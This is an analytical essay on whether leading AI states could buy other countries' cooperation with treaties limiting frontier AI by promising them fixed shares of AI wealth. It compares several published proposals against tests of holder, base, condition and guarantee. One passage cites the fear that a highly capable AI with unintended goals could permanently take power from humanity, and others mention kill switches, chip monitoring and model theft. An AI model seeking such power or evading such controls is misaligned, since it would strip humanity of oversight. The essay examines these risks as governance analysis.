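# Assured shares of AI wealth for nations as an inducement to international cooperation

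## What states would be asked to give up, and what could be shared with them

An assured share of AI wealth is a claim, fixed in advance, to a set portion of the money that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) produces. A state or its people would hold the claim under stated conditions. Several researchers have proposed that the countries leading in AI offer such shares to other countries, or to one another, in return for cooperation, such as not building the most powerful systems or joining an international agreement to control them. A precedent is the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and eventually disarm.

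### Who holds what at the end of 2026

The most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time are called frontier AI. Companies create them by training, an automated process that runs on thousands of specialised chips and sets the billions of numbers inside the model. The chips' calculating capacity is called compute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) calls the countries that host developers of these models frontier AI states. In January 2025 it listed chiefly the United States and China, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were also trying to reach the frontier. In August 2026 the United States and China still accounted for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg.

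The United States is far ahead of China in AI compute and revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's six leading AI firms earn roughly a tenth as much AI revenue as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Every other country is a non-frontier state, but some of them control things the leaders need. Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, notes that ASML, a company in the Netherlands, has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. Two Japanese firms, Canon and Nikon, compete in the older generation of the technology. ASML builds only about forty of its extreme ultraviolet machines a year, according to *The Geography of Compute*, and in Taiwan (whose statehood China disputes)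 the manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce over 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Two South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside these processors. The historian Chris Miller, speaking in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains*, concluded that no country, including the United States and China, is close to self-sufficient in semiconductors.

Electricity and building sites are less scarce, but few countries can supply them quickly. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), new AI data centres pay best in the United States and the UAE, largely because big projects there start running soonest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland,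 Canada and India. South Korea, despite its memory chip industry, had no publicly known major AI computing site in operation.

What a government can offer also depends on whether its country hosts parts of the AI supply chain, is home to the firms that run them, or both. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides AI production into 137 elements, from raw materials to data centres, and records who supplies each. Firms headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is produced there, so the Swiss government could place obligations on companies whose factories are abroad. Vietnamese firms supply one element, but four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing, so its government could admit inspectors to foreign-owned factories. Many countries in Africa, South America and eastern Europe have few elements by either measure.

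### What an agreement might ask

A full draft treaty exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task until someone knows how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Its limits on training use a unit called the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation:

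- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about four times that much for its R1 model, so the ceiling lies below what companies had already done by 2025.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they may do as they like.

To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Members would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. They would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement, and could escalate to sanctions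 or to disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades.

Other proposals would require states to give up less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several and found that the threshold at which controls begin ranges from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Some of these proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models above the threshold. The treaty the paper recommends would allow large training runs under audit and give a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause them. So a state might have to give up frontier training altogether, or only frontier training outside an agreed regime.

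Any of these rules would fail if developers could escape it by moving abroad. A company barred from a training run at home would look for a country with spare electricity and fast permits. The UAE's place in the ranking above suggests how much its refusal to host such a company would matter.

An agreement could ask states for restraint, participation or both. Restraint means not doing something they could do, such as training the most capable models outside the regime. Participation means joining the agreement and carrying out its duties, such as inspections or chip controls. The United States and China would give up more through restraint than through participation. A country without chips, or the money to buy them, gives up almost nothing today by promising never to train a frontier model.

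But that promise gains value with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four years at that rate (3<sup>4</sup> = 81), a run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would do what 10<sup>24</sup> does now, and many more countries could afford it. Scher and colleagues think a halt binding only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

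Even a country that isn't seen as an AI power can make a difference as soon as it joins an agreement. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling. Malaysia could probably contribute more to an agreement through customs enforcement than by pledging not to train AI models.

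### Why some researchers want such agreements

Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control. Training produces a model's behaviour automatically, and nobody can reliably choose a model's goals or determine them afterwards. A system much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, might permanently take power from humanity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

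Racing makes the danger worse. A developer that stops to test its systems may lose to one that does not. Governments face the same pressure, which is one reason the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed think national laws are insufficient. Another fear is that whoever first builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A government can want an agreement for this reason alone, even if it thinks fears of runaway AI are exaggerated.

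Scher and colleagues concede that under their treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would surrender its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and investors would lose money. They wrote in late 2025 that the political will for it did not exist. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions about AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these agreements limits training runs. Salib (2026), in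 *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

### What could be shared, and for what purpose

If an agreement requires its members to give something up, its sponsors may have to offer something in return. Benefit sharing means giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or money earned from AI, the three categories that Dennis and colleagues use.

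*Development resources* are the compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods used to make AI. Several governments could, for example, jointly pay for compute and let researchers from poorer countries use it, much as European states pooled their money for particle physics at CERN.

*Access to systems* means the use of finished models. A company might share access by charging less in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income.

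*Financial proceeds* are the profits and tax revenue that AI brings in. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends across the world.

An assured share would normally be paid in money, which is an advantage in a deal about restraint. A state that receives chips and training methods is better able to build the models that the agreement forbids. Dennis and colleagues cite work suggesting that a transfer of technology can tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, because it now has a chance of winning. Money carries less of this risk, though a government could still spend it on chips. It is also more flexible than a gift in kind, but it gives the recipient no say over how AI develops. Votes, vetoes and physical control over AI development are forms of power sharing, which is a separate matter. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues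 would at first reserve the seats on its governing council for the United States and China.

Dennis and colleagues also sort the reasons for sharing. Some people want to speed up economic growth in poor countries. Others want those countries to achieve technological self-determination, the ability to develop and regulate technology according to their own needs. Governments may also have geopolitical aims, such as winning allies, calming a race or persuading other states to accept safety rules. An assured share offered as an inducement serves these geopolitical aims, and the giver can withhold it from a state that does not keep its side of the exchange.

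Who gets paid depends on the motive. Someone concerned with growth would send money to Ethiopia and none to the Netherlands, which is already rich, but someone buying cooperation would consider the Netherlands early because of ASML. The motives can also conflict. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, and a recipient that has planned its budget around foreign payments is worse off if they stop.

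### Whether the wealth would spread anyway

All this assumes that AI's profits would otherwise stay in a few places. The usual argument is that the market tends towards a few winners because training a model is expensive, while serving one more customer costs little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its fixed costs most thinly and put the surplus into its next model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Five American companies already held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their profits go to shareholders, and governments elsewhere may find little to tax.

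The other channel is work, because income moves from workers to the owners of the machines if AI replaces a large part of human labour. Poorer countries could suffer twice over, according to Dennis and colleagues, since many of them rely on cheap labour to compete in world trade. Abecassis and colleagues argue that non-frontier states therefore face a choice between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weak without them.

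A counterargument is that benefit sharing is redundant because markets will spread the gains anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this argument seriously. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total, and the price of using the leading models keeps falling. Hardly anyone needs to build a model to benefit from one. The obstacles Dennis and colleagues list are real but may shrink. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection.

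The objection is strong when applied to the use of AI but weaker when applied to its ownership. A clinic in Addis Ababa may gain a great deal from a cheap model while the profit goes to California. But if competition pushes prices close to cost, users everywhere gain and little profit is left to divide, so an assured share would be worth least when it was least needed. It would be worth most if a few firms kept their prices well above cost.

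An agreement could itself slow the spread of AI through the market. Free models spread only if companies keep releasing them, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to block releases once the models become dangerous enough. A treaty with a training ceiling and export controls would slow the spread further, at least for states that stayed out. A government that now expects to get cheap AI whether or not it signs has little reason to trade its cooperation for a share of the profits. It would have more reason if it expected free models to become scarce.

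## What makes a share assured, tested on the proposals made so far

A government considering whether to trade its cooperation for a share of AI's profits needs to know what it would own. The term "benefit sharing" is too loose to specify this, because Dennis and colleagues use it for any effort to widen access, and a leading state can make such an effort without owing anyone anything. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI benefit sharing* adds that people still dispute what counts as "sharing" and as a "benefit".

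An offer to share AI wealth may not include an assured share. To tell whether it does, a government can ask who holds the claim, what the share is calculated from, what conditions apply, and what guarantees it.

### Holder, base, condition and guarantee

The *holder* must be a particular party, whether a government, a public fund or individual citizens. If a claim belongs to "humanity" or "the developing world", nobody can collect on it until someone decides who acts for them.

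The *base* is the quantity a share is a percentage of, and the choice of base can matter more than the percentage. Suppose an AI company takes in $1 trillion a year and spends $900 billion. Five per cent of its revenue is $50 billion, but 5% of its profit is $5 billion. If the company then books another $100 billion as the cost of training its next model, its profit falls to zero and a holder of the profit share gets nothing.

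Equity, or part-ownership of the company, protects the holder better in this case, because reinvested money should raise the value of the shares. But a company can issue new shares. Someone who owns 10 of 100 shares owns only 8% after the company issues 25 more. This does no harm if the new investors pay a fair price, but if insiders get the new shares cheaply, they take value from everyone else. Tax revenue is another possible base, though the legislature of the country collecting it can cut the rate. A third is a country's entire output, which would be hard to hide in a company's accounts but would include a lot of income that has nothing to do with AI.

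The *condition* is what the holder must do, or refrain from doing, to keep the claim. It should be precise enough for the holder to know whether it is complying, and it should be the only ground on which the payer can stop paying. If the payer can also withhold the money over a trade quarrel or a vote it dislikes at the United Nations, the holder is relying on the payer's goodwill.

The *guarantee* is whatever prevents the payer from stopping payment, or makes stopping worse for the payer than continuing. It might come from a court, a third party that holds money in escrow, or valuable property on the holder's own territory.

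### Aid, stock and votes

Foreign aid usually fails the tests of base and guarantee. The donor's legislature sets the amount each year, and the recipient has no remedy if the legislature cuts it. If the United States gave Kenya $1 billion a year and called it an AI dividend, this would still be aid unless Kenya had a right to the money and the amount rose with AI wealth.

An opportunity to buy stock at full price does not make a country richer at the time of purchase. A government that pays $1 billion for shares worth $1 billion may profit later, but it bears the risk itself, and a country without $1 billion to spend gets nothing. As an inducement, the offer is worth the difference between the shares' value and their price, so a state that could buy the same shares for $400 million would gain $600 million. Permission to buy at full price also has some value if the company would otherwise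 be closed to foreigners, but probably much less.

Votes give influence over what a company or project does, and a share can carry votes, a right to profits, or both. A government that fears what AI might do to it may want the votes more than the money, but an assured share need not include any votes.

A leading state can also offer the use of its best models, military protection, defensive technology, or a place in the discussions about how to test new systems. It might use these to bring other countries into an agreement on safe development, or to keep allies and chip suppliers on its side so that it stays far enough ahead to slow down and test its own systems. A frightened ally could value protection more than any dividend. But these benefits usually come as favours or alliances, because a country can't own a percentage of something like a security guarantee.

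### Chips and unspecified benefits

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a package of three commitments loosely inspired by the nuclear treaties. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of AI, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from states that stayed out. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the rules. The countries that stood to gain most from AI would have to fund benefits for other members, especially in the Global South, partly to compensate them for the burdens of regulation.

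Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help with adapting models to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in working out what would attract them. Some people in the Global South think that the benefit programmes of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) delivered less than was promised. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

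*Chips for Peace* specifies a holder (the member states) and a condition (regulating AI and withholding chips from outsiders), but no base or portion. A member could receive a few discounted software licences or 1% of America's AI tax revenue, and either would fit the description. The main penalty for breaking the rules is expulsion, which would cut a state off from frontier hardware and software. This threatens recipients such as Kenya more than payers such as the United States, which designs most of the chips and builds most of the models. If the United States stopped paying, the other members would have to persuade countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to withhold equipment from it.

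O'Keefe points out the opposite danger, that a country might accept chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leave the agreement and keep what it had received. Paying money in instalments largely avoids this, because a state that leaves forfeits the remaining instalments. But if the payer can stop the money after a breach, it can also stop it without one. A share is therefore assured only if someone other than the payer decides whether the recipient has broken the rules.

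*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a body. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers now control has 6 to 59. The agency would also promote research and benefit sharing.

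A certified country, though, gets only permission to buy chips, which it still has to pay for. France would suffer if it lost that permission, but a country that cannot afford a large data centre would hardly be affected. And because the reward is chips, restraint depends entirely on the domestic rules. The reward could also lose its value. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

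### Shares for sale to everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments anywhere be able to buy stock in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. There would be one or more of these companies, probably American. Bostrom regards the plan as an improved version of what already happens, and part of its appeal is that it needs no new international organisation.

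Bostrom illustrates the plan with three classes of shares, all of which pay out profits. Class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten, and class C shares a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares. The company might sell class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and might limit any one country to, say, 20% of the stock.

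Countries have to accept the framework only to get extra votes, so a country that rejected it could still buy class A shares and collect dividends. Governments that wanted to use the plan to induce restraint would have to bar countries that refused from buying those shares. That would undercut one of Bostrom's main reasons for opening class A to all, which is that rivals who own part of a project have less cause to be hostile to it.

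Bostrom's plan offers the strongest guarantee of those considered here. The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could place data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. Bostrom relies above all on ordinary property law, because a government that took stock from foreigners would weaken the rules that protect its own citizens' wealth. Powerful Americans would also own the same stock, which would give it defenders in Washington that a new treaty fund for poor countries would lack.

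But nobody receives a share without paying for it. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they held equal stakes in a nationalised American project and everyone else held none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The open market is therefore slightly more equal than the nationalised project would be, but it is still very unequal, since the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth.

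Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy stock on behalf of people who cannot. If the leading states gave a country's national fund the stock, or the money to buy it, in return for the country's restraint, the fund would hold an assured share.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill would set such stock aside from the start. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The project is modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that grew out of an American plan of the early 1960s (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). MacAskill presents the note as unfinished and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, but it is the only proposal considered here that gives figures for what each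 group of countries would own.

There would be nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it likelier that China will join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would agree to ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

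- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" get 10%, half of it divided equally by country and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

The founders invest in proportion to their equity, and later members buy theirs, so most of the equity is paid for. Only the 10% reserve goes to countries that have put in no money. MacAskill notes that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors put in that much and the project were worth the same amount, the reserve would be a gift of $100 billion.

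A country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members. The threshold is a thousand times higher than the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty, so most governments could comply without changing anything they now do. In return they would receive:

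- a fraction of the project's profits
- cheap but restricted access to its models
- the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable.

Countries that lose their good standing lose these benefits, and members shut them out of AI-related trade. An exporter such as Brazil could easily lose more from that exclusion than from losing the dividend. The scheme rewards compliance and leaves countries that refuse worse off than they are today. MacAskill wants to give countries outside the project a reason not to steal its models, spy on it or race against it. Full members would also gain influence over the project and the right to buy frontier chips, so countries would still have some reason to join.

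The members decide who is in good standing. Their votes are proportional to their equity, and the draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for this decision. The founders together have 67%, just enough to decide without anyone else, and no majority can form against the United States, which has 52%. Companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought the entire 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could decide alone. MacAskill's main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard. Neither version gives an accused country a court to appeal to. The project can also change the training threshold, so those who pay the shares can change the condition for receiving them.

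They can also change the payment, since amending the treaty takes the same two-thirds. The whole arrangement is temporary, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The 10% would therefore be renegotiated at about the time it became valuable. MacAskill would protect the founders against an American takeover by putting kill switches in the data centres and splitting the model weights among the founders, but countries that are merely in good standing would have neither kill switches nor a share of the weights.

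### Plan A's offer to other countries

The United States would lead MacAskill's project, and China might join later. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, begins with an agreement between the two countries. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, in part by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect, and would raise the permitted level of AI ability together.

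Other countries join later in the scenario. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the offer to them in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They would follow the rules, with some ill-defined status between observer and voter. In exchange they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of future AI-generated wealth. Alexander considers the offer a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

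If that is right, the share is a gift, and the givers can make it as small as they like. But Alexander's reasoning holds only if the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment do what the two great powers tell them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses the plan in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to the interview's summary, the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. A government that the plan needs to include can ask for more than a token share.

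Alexander's summary gives neither a percentage for the foreign share nor the total it would be taken from. The scenario is much more specific about what Americans would get. A "citizen's dividend", which rises with the production of computing power, starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. A country that had accepted a fixed $25,000 per person in 2033 would be getting 1.6% of the American payment by 2035. If growth were anywhere near this fast, a promise of a fixed sum would soon be worth almost nothing compared with a promise of a fixed portion.

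Canada and Mongolia get a more definite role. The scenario raises the concern that if the agreement broke down, both sides would race again with far more chips than before. Each power therefore builds its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy the chips first. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which both hosts receive monetary payments, jobs and "a share in the new AI economy".

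Canada and Mongolia would earn something close to rent for providing land and accepting the danger of having a superpower's most valuable property on it. They could bargain hard, because the plan needs sites like theirs. But they could not hold the data centres as security in the way Bostrom imagines, because Mongolia would find any data centre it seized in ruins, whereas Bostrom's hosts might gain a working one.

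For everyone else, the condition is to follow rules that do not exist yet. In the scenario, governments ban a training method when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is hardly a procedure, since countries sign agreements to replace shouting and threats with something more predictable. One of the scenario's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true for the United States and China, which can threaten each other, but a small country would be accepting whatever restrictions the powerful countries later agreed on, in return for an amount they had not specified.

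The share could also end early. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the scenario's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. A government should therefore expect only about even odds of receiving its later payments, unless a separate fund survived the agreement.

In the scenario's epilogue, the base becomes the resources of distant galaxies. People receive claims to these resources and may sell them, according to the critique *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*. Another option under consideration is to hand out 10% of the resources at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. These claims have a holder and a base, but citizens could receive them even if their government did not restrain its AI development.

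### A pledge without a condition

The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, completely separates sharing from bargaining. AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. The base is clear, a company could state the portion in its pledge, and a court could enforce the pledge if it were a binding contract. But the money is for the general good, so no particular state has a claim to it, and no state has to do anything to benefit.

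The pledge is a poor inducement because it pays countries whether or not they sign. A payment gives a government a reason to sign only to the extent that the government would get more by signing than by refusing. A country that would receive $2 billion either way gains nothing by signing. The pledge might still make a race slightly less intense, because a government that expects some of the winner's wealth loses less by coming second. But a government that had raced and lost would benefit as much as one that had held back.

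A company could add a condition to its pledge, for instance by paying only the countries that a body like Belfield's agency had certified. It would then be conducting foreign policy, which it could probably do only with its own government's permission. The company also cannot bind that government, which could tax the profits away before the pledge took effect. A pledge therefore needs the host state's backing to work as a diplomatic offer.

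### The proposals compared

None of the proposals meets all four parts of the definition. Intelsat for AGI comes closest, but it lacks a reliable guarantee, which is the part Open Global Investment does best.

| Proposal | Holder | Base and portion | Condition | Guarantee | All four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Member states | None stated | Regulate AI, withhold chips from outsiders | Weak against the main payers | No |
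| Secure Chips Agreement | Certified states | None; permission to buy chips | Certified domestic rules | Not applicable without a share | No |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can pay | Company equity, as much as the buyer can afford | None for profits; extra votes may require safety rules | Property law, pledges by the host state, data centres abroad | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries in good standing | 10% of the project's equity | No unapproved training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, no aggression | Weak: the payers judge compliance and can amend the treaty | No, but closest |
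| Plan A, general offer | Other countries | "A share", with no figure | Follow rules still to come | None stated | No |
| Plan A, data centre hosts | Canada and Mongolia | Payments and "a share", with no figure | Host a rival's data centres | Some bargaining power, no usable security | No |
| Windfall Clause | No particular state | A portion of very large company profits | None for states | Contract law, if the pledge is binding | No |

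## When a share would change a state's decision

A promise could have a clear holder, base, condition and guarantee and still leave a government's decision unchanged. It works as an inducement only if four things are true:

1. The government's choice matters to the agreement.
2. Without the share, the government would refuse to join, or would join and cheat.
3. The share is worth more to the government than its outside option, which is what it can expect to get by refusing.
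4. The government believes that it will receive the money.

### The participation condition

The value of the share and the chance of payment combine in one inequality, the participation condition:

*s* × *W* × *p* ≥ *O*

Here *s* is the state's share, *W* is the pool's expected wealth if the agreement goes ahead, *p* is the probability that the state gets paid, and *O* is the value of its outside option. *O* includes any compliance costs the state would avoid by refusing and excludes anything it would receive either way.

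Suppose a government expects to earn $4 billion a year by renting sites to foreign developers who want to train models outside the agreement. The sponsors offer it 0.5% of a pool that should reach $2 trillion a year, or $10 billion a year. The government puts the chance of payment at 60%, so it values the offer at $6 billion and signs. It would refuse if it put the chance below 40%, since 40% of $10 billion is $4 billion. It would also refuse if a rival power offered it another $3 billion a year to stay out. The sponsors would then have to raise the share to about 0.58% for it to sign.

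The size of the pool depends on the agreement. A treaty that halted frontier AI would also hold back much of the wealth it promised to share. If the pool reached only $500 billion, the government would value its 0.5% at $1.5 billion, and the sponsors would have to offer about 1.33% to persuade it to sign. Shares therefore suit agreements that let AI development continue, such as MacAskill's project or Plan A, better than the treaty of Scher and colleagues, which might stop development for decades.

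A government that signs may still cheat. Say this one could join and secretly rent out a site for $3 billion a year. If inspectors caught it, it would lose a share that it values at $6 billion, so it would cheat unless they had at least a 50% chance of catching it. If the share were doubled, a 25% chance would be enough. A larger share can partly make up for weak inspections, but without any inspections even a huge share would not prevent cheating.

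### States that would sign anyway

Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks of AI better. A government that fears extinction gains from the agreement itself, so paying it to join could be a waste. But a government may fear AI and still refuse to sign. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which all states benefit if everyone follows common safety standards, and each has an incentive to ignore them. If every country except Argentina complied, Argentina would get most of the safety and keep its freedom to build an AI industry.

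Joining also costs money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the treaty, notes that members have to monitor the countries that stay out. This costs most at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. Small countries would find it hardest, because they have smaller economies and less developed intelligence services. Companies may also lobby against joining, because competitors in non-member countries would escape the costs of compliance. The team proposes that the United States and China do much of the early monitoring, and that wealthy members give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. If expense is a country's only objection to joining, these measures are a cheaper answer than a share of AI wealth.

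The sponsors can't easily tell which countries would sign only if paid. If only reluctant governments get money, a government that already intends to sign has an incentive to look reluctant. Paying all members on the same basis removes this incentive, but some of the money goes to countries that would have signed without it.

### Which states' choices matter

The non-frontier states with the most leverage are those that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If the United States set out to build AGI alone, MacAskill writes in Forethought's note, these countries and other democracies could withhold chips or lithography machines, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or start a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill admits that many of these moves seem far-fetched today, but governments might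 behave very differently if they expected another country's AGI to leave them powerless. The threats might not need to be very credible, because MacAskill's plan would require the United States to give up little.

Alexander disagrees, writing in Astral Codex Ten that every important chip company and factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Dennis and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands have cooperated with American export controls. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a halt, because the controls left their companies with many other customers. MacAskill thinks that chip firms need not be worse off for refusing to supply countries such as China if the international project greatly increases demand. A halt would bring no such increase, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have much more reason to demand compensation.

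Other states matter because forbidden work could move to them. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which sets out the new rule, also restricts chip exports to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A developer that cannot import chips can use them over the internet, so a country with data centres can undermine an agreement without building any AI itself. It could also take in researchers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, and even a handful could greatly strengthen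 a non-member's programme.

A state with skilled hackers could steal a finished model. Russia, for example, might obtain a frontier model this way without training one, though it would still need chips to run it on a large scale.

Most other countries could do little damage by refusing today. India is an exception because of its customers. Tech Policy Press described it in April 2025 as the largest open market for the technology giants and the second-largest market for OpenAI. The prospect of losing Indian users might worry American firms more than an Indian plan to train a frontier model would. Smaller countries could gain some of this power by bargaining over market access as a group.

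### Whether the leading states need to pay the others

Alexander regards a share for other countries as a courtesy, since they can't do much with AI. That might change during an agreement, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Alexander expects this to become a pressing problem within a few decades, once university-grade hardware might be enough, and wants the agreement to have achieved its purpose by then. If it takes longer, countries that could once be ignored will be able to break it.

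The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling the supply of chips could succeed without every country joining. Outsiders would get no new chips, and their existing ones would wear out and become obsolete. They could not secretly train a model on members' chips over the internet, because inspectors would check what each large cluster was running. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. As a last resort, the coalition would seize or disable the hardware of a country that still seemed to be approaching superintelligence.

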